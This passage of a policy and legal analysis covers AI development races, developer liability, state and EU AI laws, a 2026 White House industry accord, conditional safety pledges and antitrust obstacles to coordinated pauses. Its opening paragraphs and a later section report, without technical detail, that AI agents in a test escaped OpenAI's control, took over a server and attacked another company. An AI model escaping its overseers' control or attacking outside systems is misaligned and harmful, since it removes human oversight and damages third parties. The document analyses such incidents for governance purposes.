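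OpenAI knew in general that such models could attack computer systems, because it was testing them for that ability. By 5 July, it also knew that agents had taken over one of its own servers. It is much less clear that anyone senior expected them to attack another company. On the public evidence, negligence is easier to support than the conscious disregard that punitive damages require. Internal messages about the decisions of 27 June and 7 July could change that.

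There is even less evidence of a competitive motive. The model behind most of the attack was for internal research, and OpenAI did not intend to release it, so this was not a case of releasing a model to keep up with rivals. The complaint blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", but its introduction does not identify a rival or a launch date. By contrast, in a June suit over ChatGPT, the Florida Attorney General alleged that an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race" drove OpenAI to cause harm despite knowing the danger. An investigator looking for a motive in the California case should ask who wanted the tests to resume after two days, and what depended on the results.

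California does not need to prove a motive. It is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, and wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but an order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter far more than the penalties.

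Florida's suit is harsher as pleaded. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state claims both negligence and strict liability, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The suit also tries to make Altman personally liable. Personal liability would give an executive a reason for caution that a company fine does not, because shareholders pay the fine.

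### What the law requires before a release

Lawsuits come after the harm. A few newer laws impose duties on developers beforehand, but most of them require disclosure and let the developer decide how much risk to take.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI system evading its developer's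 control.

The act sets no maximum risk. The developer in the test case could lawfully release at a 5% risk if its own framework allowed that and it described the assessment honestly. If it broke its framework, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with a $300 million gain from being first.

New York came closer to prohibiting such a release. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's. Developers have until 1 January 2027 to comply, so the amended act does not govern releases in 2026. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so it is worth checking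 that either statute still stands before relying on it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most demanding of the three. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and must not put a model on the European market if its risk exceeds that level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine such developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

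The developer still proposes its own threshold, though the EU's AI Office can object. Even so, a written threshold makes a later investigation much simpler. If the managers in the test case had promised in January not to release above 2%, they could hardly claim in June that 5% had seemed acceptable.

Developers can also make their safety commitments depend on what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the overall risk had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. A law that requires developers to follow such frameworks would still let them use these exceptions.

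### Whistleblowers as evidence of knowledge

A remedy that depends on what managers knew is of little use if nobody outside the company can find out. The safety staff who gave managers the estimate are best placed to reveal this, but they risk their jobs, and sometimes their company shares, by speaking out. Until OpenAI changed its exit agreements in May 2024, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company.

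SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. In the test case, the protection would cover the safety team if "serious failure" meant a failure on the scale the act describes. It might not cover a salesperson who saw the estimate in a meeting. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have also protected people who report breaches of its AI Act.

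The law also requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share what comes through it with officers and directors at least every quarter. These reports are valuable in court because punitive damages against a company in California depend on what its officers, directors and managing agents knew or approved. A dated report with a number in it, delivered to the board before the release, would settle much of the argument about what the board knew. But quarterly sharing is slow for companies racing to release, and a warning filed the week before a launch may not reach the directors until the system is public.

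Whistleblowers' evidence needs the same checks as any other warning, because a protected employee can still be wrong.

### Whether punishing knowledge rewards not testing

Punishing managers more heavily for what they knew gives them more reason not to find out. Suppose a court would add $5 billion in punitive damages if the managers had read the 5% estimate. For a developer determined to release now, commissioning the estimate would add $250 million to its expected costs. Skipping it would avoid that cost and leave the danger unchanged. Ford's crash tests helped persuade the jury to rule against it, and a more careless company would not have run them.

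Strict liability largely removes this problem for compensation. If the developer will owe $10 billion for a failure regardless of what it knew, it saves nothing by staying ignorant. It also has a reason to pay for testing, because it needs to know about the 5% risk to see that waiting would save it $400 million in expected damages. This works only while the developer can pay, so a company close to bankruptcy may still prefer not to test.

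Where punishment depends on knowledge, the law usually treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is willfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoids learning of it. A manager who cancelled a test after engineers said it would probably go badly might well qualify, but one who never asked the engineers probably would not. That gap is a good reason to require testing by law, so that skipping a test is itself a violation and nobody has to prove why it was skipped. Developers could still choose easy tests, so outside evaluators or regulators need some say in what gets tested.

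Developers are also less free to stop testing than the objection implies, because they have to test a system to know whether customers will buy it, and those tests will reveal some dangerous faults. They are more likely to keep testing but write less down, recording "some concerns" in the minutes instead of 5%. Protected whistleblowers are the best available check on this, since they can testify to what people said aloud.

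Legislators could instead forbid claimants from using a developer's test results against it. Similarly, claimants in US federal courts generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant had been negligent, partly so that people aren't afraid to make repairs. But applying this rule to tests would hide the most important fact in the test case. It would make more sense to reduce the penalty for a developer that tested thoroughly and acted on the results, but not for one that read the results and released anyway.

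The objection is harder to answer in the California suit, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test meant to show what safeguards a model needs. If the state wins, other developers might run fewer dangerous tests. A court could limit that effect by allowing OpenAI to continue its tests but ordering it to contain and monitor them properly. It could also make clear that releasing a powerful model without testing it will put a developer in a worse legal position than running a test that goes wrong.

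## Choosing remedies aimed at the competition

A lawsuit against the developer in the test case may do little to reduce the pressure on the next developer. If damages are too small or too uncertain to outweigh the gain from being first, another company with a rival three months away will make the same choice. A remedy aimed at the competition changes the choice for both companies. If the rival also had to bring its risk down to 1% before releasing, the developer's managers could spend six months on safety work without losing customers to a company that had skipped it.

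### What a common rule has to do

A common rule needs a limit that outsiders can check. A maximum level of risk comes closest to what the public cares about, but developers estimate the risk themselves and would have a reason to keep the estimates low. A fixed waiting period is easy to check but delays safe systems for as long as dangerous ones. A cap on the computing power used to make AI more capable requires inspectors to tell that work apart from safety research, and one experiment may serve both purposes.

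The rule also has to bind every company that could take business from one that complied, and somebody has to detect breaches quickly. As Gan points out, if everyone else obeys, a developer that secretly speeds up still improves its chance of winning the market. Penalties have to outweigh that gain. If releasing early is worth $300 million, as in the earlier example, and inspectors catch half of all breaches, the fine must exceed $600 million, or $3 billion if they catch only one in ten. An order to withdraw the system might work better, because it takes away the gain.

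Appeals to developers' consciences have a poor record. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 33,000 people signed it, according to Choi and colleagues, but no developer paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

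How much enforcement a rule needs depends on why the companies are racing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. Gan's developers are in that position, so a voluntary pledge between them would collapse. But some of the firms in Choi and colleagues' model rush only because they expect the other to. Neither would want to break a pledge if it trusted the other to keep it, so a believable public announcement might be enough. Managers' messages may show which situation their company was in, if they discussed what they would do once the rival had agreed to wait.

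### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan, who analyses its text, describes four layers of controls and audits for each company:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
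2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent board committee that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They wrote that they were "committed to doing this", and that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord goes further than the 2023 letter on detection, but it lacks the letter's one strength, a limit on speed:

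| What a common rule needs | Open letter, 2023 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on speed | No training beyond GPT-4's level for at least six months | None |
| Every competitor bound | Nobody bound | Six companies, voluntarily |
| Detection of breaches | None | Outside auditors, whose results need not be public |
| Penalties | None | None |

The developer in the test case could set up all four layers and still release the unsafe AI. Its internal controls would have found the danger, an auditor could confirm the 5% estimate, and the board committee could read the auditor's report and approve the launch date. The accord contains no speed limit. If it did, Nvidia's signature might have mattered more, because a chip supplier could refuse to sell to a company that broke the limit.

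webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the most generous description of its force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms less kindly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That was more or less the intention. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. For Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, the trouble is that companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. In the accord's favour, the companies could start on it immediately, while a statute might take years.

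Some developers have gone further on detection than the accord requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check both its training process and its finished models, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors bank regulators sometimes place inside banks, and considers them the key to verifying any agreement to slow down. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR this kind of access, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. These evaluators could probably catch a company that broke a limit on how fast it develops AI, but neither company is yet subject to such a limit.

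### More safety research without a speed limit

A government might hope to make a race safe by requiring every developer to do more safety research. Gan tests this by increasing the share of computing power that the model's three developers must use for safety, while letting them choose how much of the rest to use for making their AI more capable.

| Computing power spent on safety | Spent on capability research when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule on speed |
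|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Spending five times as much on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, to 53.6%. The benefit would be larger if the developers did not respond by racing faster. They speed up because safety research makes each month of progress less dangerous, while the reward for finishing first stays the same. If all three had kept capability research at 50%, the chance would be roughly 46% under Gan's equations, so the extra speed cancels about a quarter of the benefit. Most of the remaining gap between 53.6% and 4.1% exists because the developers were already going too fast before safety spending rose.

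The response in the last row is probably too large. A developer that uses 25% of its computing power for safety and 75% for capability research has none left for customers. This is possible in Gan's model because it leaves out revenue earned during the race, but a real company needs revenue to pay its bills and could not speed up so much.

Better audits might instead make safety research more productive. If each month of safety research yielded a quarter more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%, provided developers kept to their old speed. But the developers in Gan's model would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61%, which would bring the chance back up to 66%. Across all the improvements Gan tried, the faster race cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

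Gan concludes that the accord can lower risk but will not slow the race. This follows almost directly from the assumption that audits affect only safety research. In practice, an audit can also affect speed if a bad result leads a board to postpone a launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. The model does not measure how often that would happen, but it gives a reason to doubt that governments can rely on safety spending without also regulating speed, even if every company spends the money honestly.

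### Publishing research immediately

Developers would also have less reason to race if none of them could get ahead. In a variation of Gan's model, all three developers publish their capability findings immediately, so they advance together and no longer compete for the prize. A discovery by one developer now brings everyone's finish forward by a third as much as it would have brought forward that developer's own finish if kept private, and it adds a third as much danger. Each developer therefore weighs benefit and danger in the same proportion as they have for the whole industry, and all three choose the same slow pace as under a common rule.

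The result depends on publication being complete and immediate, and Gan lists several ways real publication falls short. A delay gives the publisher a head start for as long as it lasts. The rivals in the test case are only three months apart, so a three-month delay could preserve the entire race. Developers might also keep their best findings private, and inspectors would find it hard to prove that a company had hidden a discovery. Foreign rivals could read whatever domestic companies published, so the policy would need to limit foreign access, which is difficult to combine with publication. Requiring companies to disclose their safety spending would be easier, but it would not stop the race, because it makes no discovery public.

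Another objection is that criminals can read published research too, which is why misuse specialists discuss reviewing it before publication. Sharing findings would also make the companies' systems more alike. In Choi and colleagues' model, this similarity makes premature release more likely, because a firm whose own system turns out to be safe can expect its rival's to be safe as well, and so has more to gain from having entered first. Immediate publication would reduce the first-mover advantage but increase the similarity, and neither model shows which effect would be larger. Publishing only safety findings would help rivals avoid accidents without giving them new capabilities, but it would leave the contest in place.

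### Promises that depend on rivals

Until there is a common rule, a developer can promise to be careful on condition that its competitors are too. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does this by allowing OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's.

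In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to hold back a dangerous model until the required safeguards were ready. The 2024 version let the company lower those safeguards if a competitor had gone ahead without equivalent ones. The February 2026 revision separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Under that revision, Anthropic would delay development if it both was ahead of its competitors and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Companies revise these policies often, so an investigator should use the version in force when the model was released.

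The case for such clauses is that they are truthful about the pressure to keep up with rivals. A company that promises to wait whatever its rivals do may break the promise when waiting becomes expensive, and the public will have relied on it in the meantime. Legislators can learn from a conditional promise which precautions a company will not take alone. Such a promise can also discourage rivals from weakening their safeguards, if they know that others will do the same in response. If a competitor has already made the same dangerous capability available to everyone, one company's strict safeguards may protect hardly anybody.

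Critics can answer that the clauses let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. If three developers have them and one drops a safeguard, the second may weaken its own, and the third can then cite two competitors. OpenAI's condition that it must stay safer than its rival slows this decline but does not prevent it, because a company can be slightly safer than a reckless rival and still be reckless. The company that benefits from the exception also decides whether its conditions are met. Anthropic's promise to delay only when it is leading gives the least protection in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is strongest.

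Neither clause would clearly excuse the managers in the test case. OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has acted, and the managers' rival had not yet released anything. Even after a rival release, the managers would have to show that their own release added no meaningful risk. If the rival's system had a 20% chance of serious failure, releasing a system with a 5% chance instead of 1% would raise the combined risk from 20.8% to 24%, which is hard to call negligible. The managers might do better under a clause like Anthropic's, by arguing that a three-month lead was not a real lead.

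A conditional promise can also encourage restraint. In an essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" and outsiders could verify it. This condition is better because one company's restraint gives others a reason to hold back too. Someone still has to organise the agreement, and competition law makes companies nervous about doing so themselves.

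### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as automatically illegal, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint promise to stop developing and releasing products looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

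Felstead uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk depends on the design. In the scheme, a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses work on it, and the others pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but probably few companies would pause. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor that runs the tests, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal agreement between the companies, which carries the most legal risk. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work are also the evidence a claimant would need to prove an illegal agreement.

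A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust liability if they agree to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. A court might treat catastrophic AI risk differently, but a company that counted on this would face years of litigation, and triple damages if it lost. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes one such suit, reported on 21 September, which alleges that four developers coordinated a slowdown, potentially harming paying subscribers.

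According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, and the Trump administration has dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse but also propose a way to structure safety talks between the companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether any exemption is needed, since existing law may already be able to recognise genuine, narrowly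 tailored safety cooperation.

The suspicion is reasonable, because Gan's common rule is the pace that would maximise the developers' joint profits, which is also what a cartel tries to do. In the model, the extra profit comes from avoiding a catastrophe that would destroy every developer's business, but the model doesn't include prices, so we can't tell from it whether customers would also pay more. The results also favour a concentrated market, since the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing developers, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. An official who took those figures at face value would approve mergers that competition law is meant to prevent.

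A statute would avoid most of these difficulties. If the law required every developer to stop at a certain level of danger, companies that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but does not expect it soon, and in the meantime favours clearer guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. The White House accord carries less legal risk than a pause, in large part because it includes no agreement on speed, although Gan cites a law firm's warning that the signatories' regular meetings could raise antitrust concerns.

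The managers in the test case cannot use competition law as an excuse for releasing, because it restricts agreements and they could have waited without one. Competitors in the United States are also generally allowed to lobby together for a new law, so an investigator can ask whether the developer supported or opposed a common rule.

### Rivals abroad

A national rule does not bind a developer in another country. Suppose two of Gan's three developers adopt the pace of the common rule, while a third, abroad, carries on as before. The formula then gives about a 40% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in an unrestricted race and 6% under a rule that binds everyone. A partial rule would therefore help considerably, but the foreign developer would finish about four years early and have roughly a 96% chance of winning the prize. Few governments would accept that, especially if the winner answered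 to a hostile state. Anthropic has likewise warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers used it to catch up.

A shorter delay is easier to accept, because a country whose developers are a year ahead can make them all wait six months and still lead. It can do this only once unless the lead grows again. The limit also matters less when the rule covers sales. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. If the rival in the test case were foreign and the danger were bad medical advice, a national rule on releases could protect the country's patients from both systems. It would protect them much less from a system that might escape its maker's control, because an escape abroad could do damage everywhere.

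Only an international agreement would cover that danger. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators first, then common limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments, where he acknowledges that verifying compliance would be hard. Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause include well-resourced developers in several countries stopping on the same terms, and agreement on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Inspectors would need enough access to confirm that work had stopped, which might expose commercial or military secrets.

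Managers often mention foreign rivals when they explain why they could not wait. An investigator should check whether the rival that was three months away was foreign. If it was in the same country, a national rule could have bound both companies, and the threat from abroad does not explain the haste.

### When common rules help liability and when they weaken it

Choi and colleagues give an economic reason to use both kinds of remedy. In their model, liability can align the firms' joint interest with society's, but each firm still has a reason to try to release first. The right amount of liability also depends on the developer's share of the product's benefits. Suppose an AI system would earn its developer $1 billion and be worth another $3 billion to its users, and a failure would do $40 billion of harm. A developer without rivals receives a quarter of the total benefit, so it makes the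 best choice for society if it is liable for a quarter of the harm, or $10 billion. Competing firms with the same liability could still release too early. Choi and colleagues would therefore also reduce the advantage of being first and the similarity between systems, and would regulate releases directly where those measures aren't feasible.

Common rules can also make liability deter companies too small to pay for the harm they cause. In the earlier example, a developer worth $5 billion stood to gain $300 million by releasing early and risked at most $200 million in extra expected damages, so it released. If a common rule held back its rival too and cut the gain to $100 million, the same damages would make it wait.

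Even the accord could help claimants seeking punitive damages in California, because an auditor's warning that reached the board committee before a launch would be strong evidence of what the directors knew. The accord does not require companies to publish auditors' reports, so a claimant would normally have to obtain them through a lawsuit.

Common rules weaken liability when compliance becomes a complete defence. If a statute protected every developer that had the accord's four layers, the managers in the test case could release at 5% and owe nothing, although a jury might otherwise have found them negligent. Standards that the companies write together could have a similar effect without a statute, by making a low level of care look like normal practice. *The T. J. Hooper* lets courts reject such a custom, but jurors may hesitate to call a company careless when independent auditors have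 approved its controls. A company with a conditional commitment could also argue that it followed its published policy when it matched a rival.

Legislators can prevent much of this by making the common rule a minimum. Breaking the rule would then count as negligence, and complying with it would be evidence of care that a claimant could still rebut. Legislators would also have to stop developers from choosing lenient auditors to keep damaging reports out of court, for example by having a regulator appoint the auditors.
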